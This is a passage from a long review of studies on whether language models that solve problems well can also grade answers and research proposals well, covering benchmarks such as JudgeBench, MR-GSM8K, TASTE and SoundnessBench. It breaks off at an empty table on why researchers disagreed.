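For people, premise 2 is a reasonable rule of thumb. A teacher who can solve quadratic equations has probably also seen many pupils get them wrong and had to explain why, so her ability to solve them is evidence of that experience as well as of the knowledge that marking requires. But a developer can train a model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers, without ever rewarding it for finding the mistake in someone else's solution. The model may learn to find mistakes anyway, but its solving accuracy is weaker evidence of that skill than the teacher's is.

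People who are fluent in a subject have usually had to understand a good deal of it. Collins needed nearly a decade among physicists to pass as one. A language model learns the vocabulary of every field from text, so sounding like an expert is much weaker evidence that it can judge like one. Collins and Evans argue that someone can understand a practice through language alone, by which they mean taking part in conversation with practitioners. Their theory could be read as favouring language models, although Collins has long held that computers can't be socialised in this way. His view predates today's models, and it is hard to say how much of what he learned from conversation is also available in text.

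People can hold inconsistent beliefs too, but a human marker who had just marked one name as correct for a company's current chief executive would probably hesitate before accepting a different one. A model judge often grades each answer in a separate conversation, without access to its earlier verdicts, so nothing in its input reveals the conflict.

Models can even produce outputs of a quality that they can't reliably recognise, which West and colleagues call the "generative AI paradox". Davidson and colleagues cite this work and consider it compatible with their own results because the tasks were different. Whether a model is better at solving or grading therefore seems to depend on the task and the model's training, so assessing models as evaluators requires experiments that compare both abilities in the same models.

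## Whether models that solve a problem can grade answers to it

Researchers began testing premise 2 directly in 2023 by measuring how well the same model produces answers and how well it recognises good ones. The strongest model then was GPT-4, so the early results are out of date. The designs still matter because later studies reused them and ran into some of the same problems.

### The first experiments

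*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, whose tasks included continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering common-sense questions. Crowd workers judged the models' responses along with the human responses that came with each dataset. The models and crowd workers also had to pick the right response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at picking the right one.

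Results on the selection test depended heavily on how obviously wrong the incorrect candidates were. On one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate in both cases. Testing a judge on obviously bad answers could therefore greatly overstate its accuracy.

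West and colleagues state their hypothesis for a task *t* as

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding, and ε is a substantial margin. In other words, a model understands less than a person who writes equally well. This is a claim about models relative to people, so a model could fit it and still be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. It is a reason not to infer from a model's essay what a teacher would infer from a student's.

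*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing grading itself. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions, then each graded the other models' answers without a reference answer. They also graded answers from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker open model that got 46% of the questions right. The researchers checked all the answers by hand, so they knew which verdicts were correct.

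| Judge | Solving accuracy | Average grading accuracy | Grading accuracy on Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 33% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 52% |

PaLM-2 solved the fewest questions but graded better than GPT-3.5. Most of the shortfall in grading came from Vicuna's answers. A judge that marked all of them correct would have been right about 46% of the time, more often than GPT-3.5 was, though the comparison is rough because Oh and colleagues left out verdicts of "I don't know". Vicuna often added new questions after answering, and the judges marked this inconsistently, so some of their errors may reflect confusion over the rubric more than ignorance of the answer.

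Oh and colleagues then looked for two kinds of mismatch between what a judge knows and how it grades. A judge might misgrade an answer to a question it had solved, or it might pass a right answer to a question it had got wrong. The counts they publish give these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Right answers accepted (questions it solved) | Wrong answers accepted (questions it solved) | Right answers accepted (questions it got wrong) |
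|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 68% | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 84% | 89% |

GPT-4 often misgraded answers to questions it had answered correctly itself. It rejected about a fifth of the right answers from other models and accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones. PaLM-2 accepted nearly every answer, and its average grading accuracy was respectable mainly because most of the answers it graded were right.

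The other mismatch, in which a judge accepts a right answer after giving a different one itself, is harder to interpret because the verdict is correct. Oh and colleagues call this "unfaithful" and suspect that judges tend to agree with whatever they are shown. This seems true of PaLM-2, which accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. GPT-4 was far more selective, so it may have recognised some answers that it couldn't recall, as the models trained on invented facts did in the experiments by Davidson and colleagues. Counting the wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted on the same questions would help to test this. GPT-4's 78% is also imprecise, because this group included only 45 right answers.

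The judges could have avoided some of these errors by choosing "I don't know". GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 did so for less than 0.5% of Vicuna's answers, and GPT-4 for 11.8%.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, found a strong link between solving and judging. They took hard questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept those it got right only some of the time. From these they made 350 pairs, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets no credit if its verdict changes.

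Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges solve the underlying questions:

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

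The 0.99 correlation between overall solving and judging scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only four models and one scored far below the rest. The overall scores also hide large differences between subjects. All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, by 5 to 27 points, and worse at judging code than at writing it, by 14 to 38 points. GPT-4o was the best judge of maths but the third-best solver, though with only 56 maths questions this could easily be chance.

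The two kinds of percentage also have different baselines. A judge that flips a coin each time it sees a pair picks the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, which is about how well Gemini did on code. A judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero. A low score may therefore reflect inconsistency as well as failure to find the bug.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-GSM8K*, found a much weaker link between solving problems and grading answers. They collected 2,999 worked solutions by a small model, MetaMath-7B, to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark on which many models already scored above 80%. About half were wrong. A judge had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. Models that solved GSM8K problems about equally well differed by more than a factor of ten on a combined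 score for these grading tasks. MetaMath-70B, a larger relative of the model that wrote the solutions, scored 0.0.

MetaMath-70B failed mostly because its developers had trained it so narrowly on solving problems that it couldn't follow Zeng and colleagues' grading instructions. Some other specialised models also went back to answering the question when the prompt was long. These failures are a clear counterexample to premise 2, but they are fairly harmless because anyone using such a judge would notice at once that it wasn't giving verdicts.

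General-purpose models varied widely in how well they graded solutions. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 70% of the correct solutions and rejected 92% of the wrong ones. Claude 3 Sonnet rejected 90% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 35% of the correct ones. When Zeng and colleagues added three graded examples to the prompt, two of them correct solutions, the share of correct solutions that Claude 3 Haiku accepted rose from 70% to 99%, but the share of wrong ones it rejected fell from 52% to 8%. The examples can't have changed its ability to do the mathematics, but it had apparently learned from them that most solutions pass.

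The disagreement between the two benchmarks is smaller than it looks. Tan and colleagues compared general-purpose models whose solving scores ranged from 40% to 65%. Many of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested were already close to the top on GSM8K, and scores that are nearly equal can't predict much. Finding the first wrong step is also harder than choosing between two answers. Zeng and colleagues think that grading uses the same skills as solving, with the extra step of comparing different lines of reasoning. These findings fit the view that solving ability helps with grading but isn't enough for it.

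### The effect of the answers being graded

Lin and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict with a larger study of 11 judges on 21 tasks. The judges were models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. Fourteen of the tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and three were sets of school mathematics problems. In the other four, a model had to say which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and the judge graded that choice. Three weaker models answered all 100 questions in each task, so each judge graded 300 answers per task.

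Solving ability and grading accuracy may be related in two ways. Models that solve more questions may also grade better, and a given model may grade more accurately on the questions it can solve. An evaluator needs to know about the first relationship to choose a judge, while the second helps in deciding which of that judge's verdicts to trust.

Lin and colleagues compared models and found that better solvers were usually better graders on MMLU-Pro, the mathematics problems and one of the four chatbot tasks, with a weaker pattern on the other three. This broadly agrees with Tan and colleagues' findings and is the study's best support for premise 2.

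In the first results, all eleven judges also graded answers better on MMLU-Pro questions they had solved than on those they had got wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a grading score (F1) of 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on the others. But Lin and colleagues realised that this gap could appear even if a judge did not use its knowledge when grading.

A judge's higher grading accuracy on questions it can solve doesn't by itself show that it is using its knowledge to grade, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Suppose a judge solves 80 of 100 questions, and the model it is grading gets 72 of those 80 right and 8 of the other 20. If the judge marks every answer correct without reading it, it will be right on 90% of the questions it can solve and 40% of those it can't. The correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly will be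 0.5.

The remedy is to hold fixed whether the graded answer is right. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge solves it, J be 1 if the judge's verdict is correct, and A be 1 if the graded answer is right. All three are 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues compute the partial correlation

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. The product in the numerator is the part of the link between solving and grading that both owe to the graded answer.

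The formula doesn't work for a judge that passes everything, because its verdicts are correct exactly when the answers are right, which makes J equal to A and the denominator zero. Suppose instead that the judge rejects a quarter of the wrong answers at random: 2 of the 8 on questions it can solve and 3 of the 12 on questions it can't. Its grading accuracy is then 92.5% on the questions it can solve and 55% on the others, and the ordinary correlation between solving and grading is 0.42. The correlation between G and A is 0.5, and between J and A it is 0.84. The numerator is 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.84 = 0, so the partial correlation correctly shows that the judge isn't using its knowledge.

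Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations for the three datasets in their main results, one for each judge on each dataset. Twenty-five were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. On the remaining five datasets, most were also below 0.3, and a few were slightly negative. They conclude that a model's judgment ability is "largely independent of its generation ability".

That conclusion seems too strong. On MMLU-Pro, all 11 partial correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.29, and each judge graded 4,200 answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A correlation of this size between two yes-or-no variables can also correspond to a large practical difference. If a judge solves 70% of questions and grades 80% of answers correctly, an ordinary correlation of 0.25 would mean that it grades about 87% of answers correctly on questions it can solve and 65% on questions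 it can't.

The correlations for school mathematics deserve less weight. The stronger judges solved nearly all of those problems, so their results depend on a few failures. Mistral Medium 3 solved every problem in one set, and its partial correlation there appears as zero because it had no failures to compare with its successes.

Leniency explains much of the judges' behaviour. Averaged over the three main datasets, the share of answers a judge passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Leniency sometimes made a weaker judge look better than a stronger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite graded correct answers more accurately than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stronger model, on questions that each had itself failed, apparently because it passed more answers, right or wrong.

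### Using the judge's own answer as a reference

If judges know more than their verdicts reflect, having them answer the question first might improve their grading. The judges in this study already had instructions to solve each problem before grading, but they could see the other model's answer while they did so. Lin and colleagues instead had the judge answer in a separate conversation, then inserted that answer into the grading prompt as a reference.

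Having the judge commit to its own answer before reading the one it grades helped considerably on questions the judge had solved. On MMLU-Pro, scores for catching wrong answers to these questions rose from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97. This is probably because a judge that reads a plausible wrong answer while solving a problem tends to follow its reasoning, which can't happen if the judge has already committed to an answer.

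The method made grading worse on questions the judge had got wrong, because the judge compared right answers with its own wrong answer and rejected them. Whether the method helps overall depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary grading once the judge solved more than about half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

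The partial correlation between solving and grading rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values were now above 0.5. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that solving accuracy becomes a reliable guide to grading accuracy. That is reasonable, but much of the increase is built into the method. For a judge that compares answers perfectly and follows its own reference every time,

grading accuracy = solving accuracy + share of questions on which both models give different wrong answers

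When the judge's answer is right, its verdict is also right. When its answer is wrong and the other model's is right, it rejects a right answer. When both are wrong, its verdict is correct only if the two wrong answers differ. In the example with 100 questions, the judge gives correct verdicts on the 80 it can solve and incorrect verdicts on the 8 that only the other model can solve. It gives between 80 and 92 correct verdicts in total, depending on how often the two models give the same wrong answer to the 12 questions that neither can solve.

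The formula also explains why the correlations were highest on the chatbot tasks, reaching 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B. Apart from ties, these tasks offer only two responses to choose between, so when the judge and the other model are both wrong, they have nearly always made the same choice. The judge therefore grades the other model's choice correctly almost exactly when its own choice is right. This makes the high correlation weak evidence about whether solving and grading have anything in common inside the model.

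Self-reference turns grading into a comparison with the judge's own answer, so the judge's accuracy at solving the problem affects its grading. The method works best when a question has one right answer in a recognisable form, and when the judge and the graded model don't make the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested it only on verdicts about single answers, so it may not work for ranking several good essays.

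### References written by experts

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using reference answers written by people. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer; the professionals marked the finance answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

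Five of the six models then served as judges. Without a correct reference, they agreed well with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference in pairwise grading, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16, barely better than chance, on questions it couldn't answer. References written by experts restored much of the agreement.

The confound that Lin and colleagues found can't easily explain this result. Every pair in the pairwise test has one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge gains nothing by being lenient. The questions a judge can't solve could still be harder to grade for other reasons, perhaps because their wrong answers are more subtle. But giving the judge an expert's answer to the question made its verdicts much better, so not knowing the answer must have been a large part of the problem.

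Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' agreement with the experts was as follows:

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by experts | 0.61 |
| An answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Giving judges an irrelevant reference made little difference, while giving them a wrong one was much worse than giving them none. So judges follow the reference and don't reliably notice when it is wrong. This matters for existing benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

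A good reference can make up for a large difference in ability. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, but with an expert's reference it could give better verdicts than GPT-4o gave without one. Someone with a limited budget may therefore get better evaluations by paying for reference answers than by paying for a stronger judge. This supports the defence from cost more than the argument from competence, because the competence comes from whoever wrote the reference.

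### Training one skill and testing the other

Comparing existing models can't fully separate solving from grading, since developers tend to improve both at once. A cleaner test is to train a model on one skill and see whether the other improves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained one copy of each model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for right answers. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own answers were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the training data. They then had the original models and both trained copies grade solutions by a different model:

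| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems, without rewarding them for finding mistakes, either had no effect on their grading or made it worse.

Training models to check answers improved their solving much more than training them to solve improved their checking. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained only to check solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve: 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. They also wrote much shorter solutions, with the largest model using about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to notice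 and correct errors as they reasoned. When given partial solutions with errors inserted, the 7B copy trained to check recovered more often than the one trained to solve.

In these models, at least, some skill transfers between the two tasks, but mostly from checking to solving, and Premise 2 needs transfer from solving to checking. The main reason for caution is the 7B model. Training on solving improved its grading by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training on checking. Chen and colleagues describe the grading gains from training on solving as marginal overall, which is fair for the average of the three models, but the largest model is the one most like the judges people use. Models above a certain size may learn to check their work as they learn to solve problems, but three small models and one subject aren't enough to tell.

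Training can also improve grading without improving solving much. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B as a judge. Its score on JudgeBench rose from 23% to 63%, close to the 66% of the far larger general-purpose model Qwen3 235B. Its solving score on MMLU-Pro fell slightly, from 55% to 53%, though it improved on some other tests. The original 23% is about what random guessing would score on JudgeBench, so some of the gain probably came from learning to give the same verdict whichever order the answers came in. Familiarity with similar questions may also have helped, because the training data included verdicts on MMLU questions, and JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from a benchmark derived from MMLU. The larger version, which started at 60%, gained only about 6 points. Even so, the smaller model's solving scores would have shown almost none of its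 improvement as a judge.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models are far more capable. Reasoning models show most clearly what has changed since GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70.7 on the combined measure that Zeng and colleagues used, compared with 50.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. It accepted 89% of right solutions and rejected 97% of wrong ones. With the same prompt on JudgeBench, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 81%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. Open models have also caught up with the older results. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 55.6 on MR-GSM8K for Qwen2.5 32B, above GPT-4 Turbo's.

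GPT-4's 64% on Vicuna's answers is therefore not good evidence about judges in late 2026. A current model would probably answer and grade nearly all of the same trivia questions correctly. The reasoning models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also gave nearly perfect word-by-word verdicts, which suggests that errors on easy verdicts are becoming rare.

Judges are likely to depend on what they can solve for longer, because evaluators keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy with ones that the best models still fail. A judge without a reference answer will struggle with some of the same questions. Tan and colleagues found some support for this when they rebuilt JudgeBench from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions it answered inconsistently. Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. Part of the drop may be because Sonnet's wrong answers were more convincing in general, since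 GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on the new pairs than on the old ones.

High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a judge and a graded model each solve 980 of 1,000 questions, and 15 of the graded model's 20 wrong answers are on questions that the judge can't solve either. The judge accepts 970 of the 980 right answers, rejects all 5 wrong answers on questions it can solve, and rejects 5 of the other 15. It has graded 98% of the answers correctly but accepted half of the wrong ones. If models from different companies often fail on the same questions, as Kelly and colleagues found, this kind of overlap should be common among the best models.

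A useful replication would take several of the strongest current models, choose questions that each solves about half the time, and report separately how often they accept right and wrong answers, with and without a reference answer. It should also cover work outside mathematics and trivia. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Models that fall this far short of the expected standard aren't a good test of whether competence brings good grading, but the exam also included legal writing, which has no single right answer to use as a reference.

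## Grading work that has no answer key

Lin and colleagues could compare solving with grading because every question in their study had a correct answer. Writing a research proposal has no correct answer, so a model's solving accuracy on that task is undefined. The closest substitute is how highly experts rate the proposals the model writes. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that a model whose proposals experts rate highly can also tell which other proposals they will rate highly.

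The methods that helped judges with trivia and finance don't work as well for grading proposals. A judge gains little from writing its own proposal first and using it as a reference, because a good proposal may look nothing like the reference. A reference written by an expert has the same problem. The experts also disagree with one another, and when two of them rank a pair of proposals differently, any verdict contradicts one of them but isn't clearly a mistake.

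Legal writing has the same problem, but the Polish exam study can't settle whether premise 2 holds there, because its models also did poorly as candidates. A better test needs models that can do the work reasonably well.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Models can already write such proposals passably. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors, and nobody noticed. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. The researchers had chosen these two from 40, so the model didn't pick out the better proposal by itself.

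For the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher first read the three proposals alone, gave each an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores.

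When the researchers read alone, their preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. It reached 83% when that researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points, but this figure comes from only 18 comparisons.

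The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label. With a limit of ten pairs per proposal, this leaves 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of the pairs and different questions in the other 74.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, which made human performance hard to measure. Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who provided the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

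The test covered nineteen models at their highest reasoning settings. Each model received the researchers' instructions and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. The overall score averages predictions over both orders of the proposals and over prompts with and without the research question. The other two columns cover only prompts that included the question.

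| | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests at the time, but they did no better than chance here. Haiku 4.5, a small model that came out nine months before either, scored higher than both.

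When both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Guessing would be unlikely to put so many models below that mark. Their explanations suggest that they often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, which Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models to ignore. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average. So part of the failure is in following the stated rules (premise 3), not in recognising good research.

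### How much 92 pairs can show

A judge that flips a coin will score from about 40% to 60% on 92 pairs. The 19 models' scores have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 points, almost exactly what 19 coin-flippers would produce. The best of 19 coin-flippers would score about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5. This comparison is rough, because different models tend to make the same mistakes and the pairs share proposals. Still, the order of the models in the table is very weak evidence of which models judge better.

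There is some evidence that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both set-ups.

Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a judge that misreads one of them can lose many points. On the 52 pairs without these proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers fell to 70%, which narrows the gap between them from 17 points to 8. Haiku 4.5 dropped from 56% to 40%, so its good overall result seems to have depended on a few proposals.

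The prompt also affects the scores. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction about a particular researcher, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Grok 4.5's fell from 58% to 50%. Giving Kimi K3 examples of the researchers' earlier judgements raised its score to 66%. So 60% isn't a firm limit on what these models can do, but reporting only the best of these figures would be a mistake, just as it would be to report only a company's best leaderboard entry.

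Another objection is that neither the researchers nor the models put much effort into the evaluation. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The leading models typically used no more than a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text, often a single word) per comparison, without any discussion.

That last difference makes the 77% a demanding standard, because it describes researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before the discussions, even preferences with strong confidence and a two-point gap matched those of other researchers only 46% of the time for proposals on the same question and 59% for proposals on different questions. It is fair to conclude that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, but a researcher reading alone might do no better than Fable 5. Averaging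 the partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, so the discussions seem to have added something that a second opinion alone did not.

The way Baig and colleagues made the proposals probably also put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question in sets of four and rated them, and only the best in each set went forward. An agent running on the same model then helped choose the final three. By the time the test began, this filtering had removed most of the weaknesses that Opus 4.6 could detect. Its score of 45% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would sort unfiltered proposals, which is an easier job and perhaps a more common one.

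### Accepting unsound plans

There is less room for opinion about whether a proposal's experiment could test its hypothesis than about whether the proposal is important. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models only about the first quality, soundness. A plan is unsound if, for instance, the test data have leaked into the training data or the chosen measure doesn't fit the claim.

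Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. The researchers kept papers on which the reviewers were reasonably confident and agreed closely, and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results. This gave 1,099 proposals, 641 of them sound and 458 unsound by the reviewers' scores.

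Twelve models judged every proposal twice. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict prompt told the model to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong. These are the acceptance rates for five of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Sound accepted (standard) | Unsound accepted (standard) | Sound accepted (strict) | Unsound accepted (strict) |
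|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 95% | 25% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 74% | 36% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 72% | 66% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 49% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 92% | 74% | 36% | 20% |

With the standard prompt, the average false acceptance rate was 74%. Telling the models to be stricter cut this to 20%, but they also rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. On average, the stricter prompt didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for the two kinds, which reflects this ability, was 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one.

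The averages obscure large differences between models. Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, and the difference between its acceptance rates grew from 25 points to 39. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the standard prompt, also with a difference of 39 points, but it rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict prompt. Someone who tested only one prompt could easily choose the wrong model.

Without a filter, 58% of the proposals are sound. If these judges screened them at their average acceptance rates, the share would rise to 63% among those that pass under the standard prompt and 72% under the strict one. The strict filter might be useful to a research group with far more proposals than it can pursue, but not to a student whose sound plan is among the 64% it rejects.

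General ability seems to help up to a point. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the twelve models, could hardly tell the two kinds of proposal apart under the standard prompt, and GPT-5.4 did far better. Among newer models, the relationship is weaker. Acceptance rates for the two kinds differed by 27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4, slightly more than with Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is roughly the pattern to expect if judging loads only moderately on the general factor.

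The labels are flawed because ICLR's reviewers read whole papers, while the models saw only the plans. A sensible plan can lead to a badly run experiment, so a model may be right to accept a plan even though the reviewers gave the paper a low score. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received. The average false acceptance rate was 65% against these labels, compared with 74% against the reviewers' labels. The mismatch may therefore explain some of the original rate, but most of the problem remains. Only one expert judged each proposal, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

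### Learning what a field publishes

A third study suggests that a much smaller model can do this kind of judging better, given the right training. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned recent journal articles into short research pitches containing only the question and the theory behind it. The judge had to say which of four tiers of journal had published the article, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

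Their most detailed comparison used 120 pitches from management research:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading reasoning models (average) | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |

The leading models had a rubric based on experts' advice, but they tended to place nearly every pitch in a favourable or middling tier. The human panel consisted of 48 people whose job is to decide what management journals publish, and about three of them rated each pitch. The panel's score excludes tied votes and has a margin of error of at least nine points, so its lead over the models is less certain than it looks.

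Qwen3 4B, a very small model by current standards, was the most accurate judge. Gong and colleagues had trained it on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with the tier of its journal. In the other seven social sciences, the best trained model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Two leading reasoning models, tested in every field, averaged about 32%. Training three models in each of the eight fields required a total of about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end chip.

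This is a problem for anyone who picks judges by general ability. Qwen3 4B was nearly twice as accurate at this task as the leading models, which would beat it on almost any general test. Size also made little difference among the four models that Gong and colleagues trained on management. All scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, although one was GPT-4.1, a far larger model. More reasoning doesn't seem to make up for the missing training. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate across the eight fields when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly.

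General ability still had some value, because the larger trained models did better when the pitches changed format or came from another field. An editor sorting submissions to one kind of journal may therefore need only a small model trained for that task, while someone whose material keeps changing has more reason to pay for a larger one. The larger model would still need training on the relevant decisions.

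It is less clear what the trained models learned. Articles were labelled by journal, so even a dull article in a top journal counts as exceptional. A model could do well by learning which topics and theories the top journals currently favour. Gong and colleagues think that the models learned more than surface cues, partly because the same fields were easy or hard for different models. But models that had learned only each field's fashions would also show that pattern if some fields follow fashion more closely than others.

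The comparison with the editors has a similar problem. Editors normally see methods and results, and these editors had not practised on thousands of labelled pitches. The result shows that a model can learn to predict where a pitch will end up better than a few editors can. It would be a stretch to conclude that the model is also better at judging which research is worth doing.

### Poor judgement or different taste

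When a leading model disagrees with experts about which proposal is better, it may have failed to identify the stronger one, or the experts' preference may be a matter of taste. A model that can't recognise good work needs replacing or more training, but one with different taste may only need to be told what the evaluator cares about. Gong and colleagues accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for true quality. The labels in TASTE call for similar caution because one researcher's preferences supplied 38 of the 92, and the top two together supplied 65.

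The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
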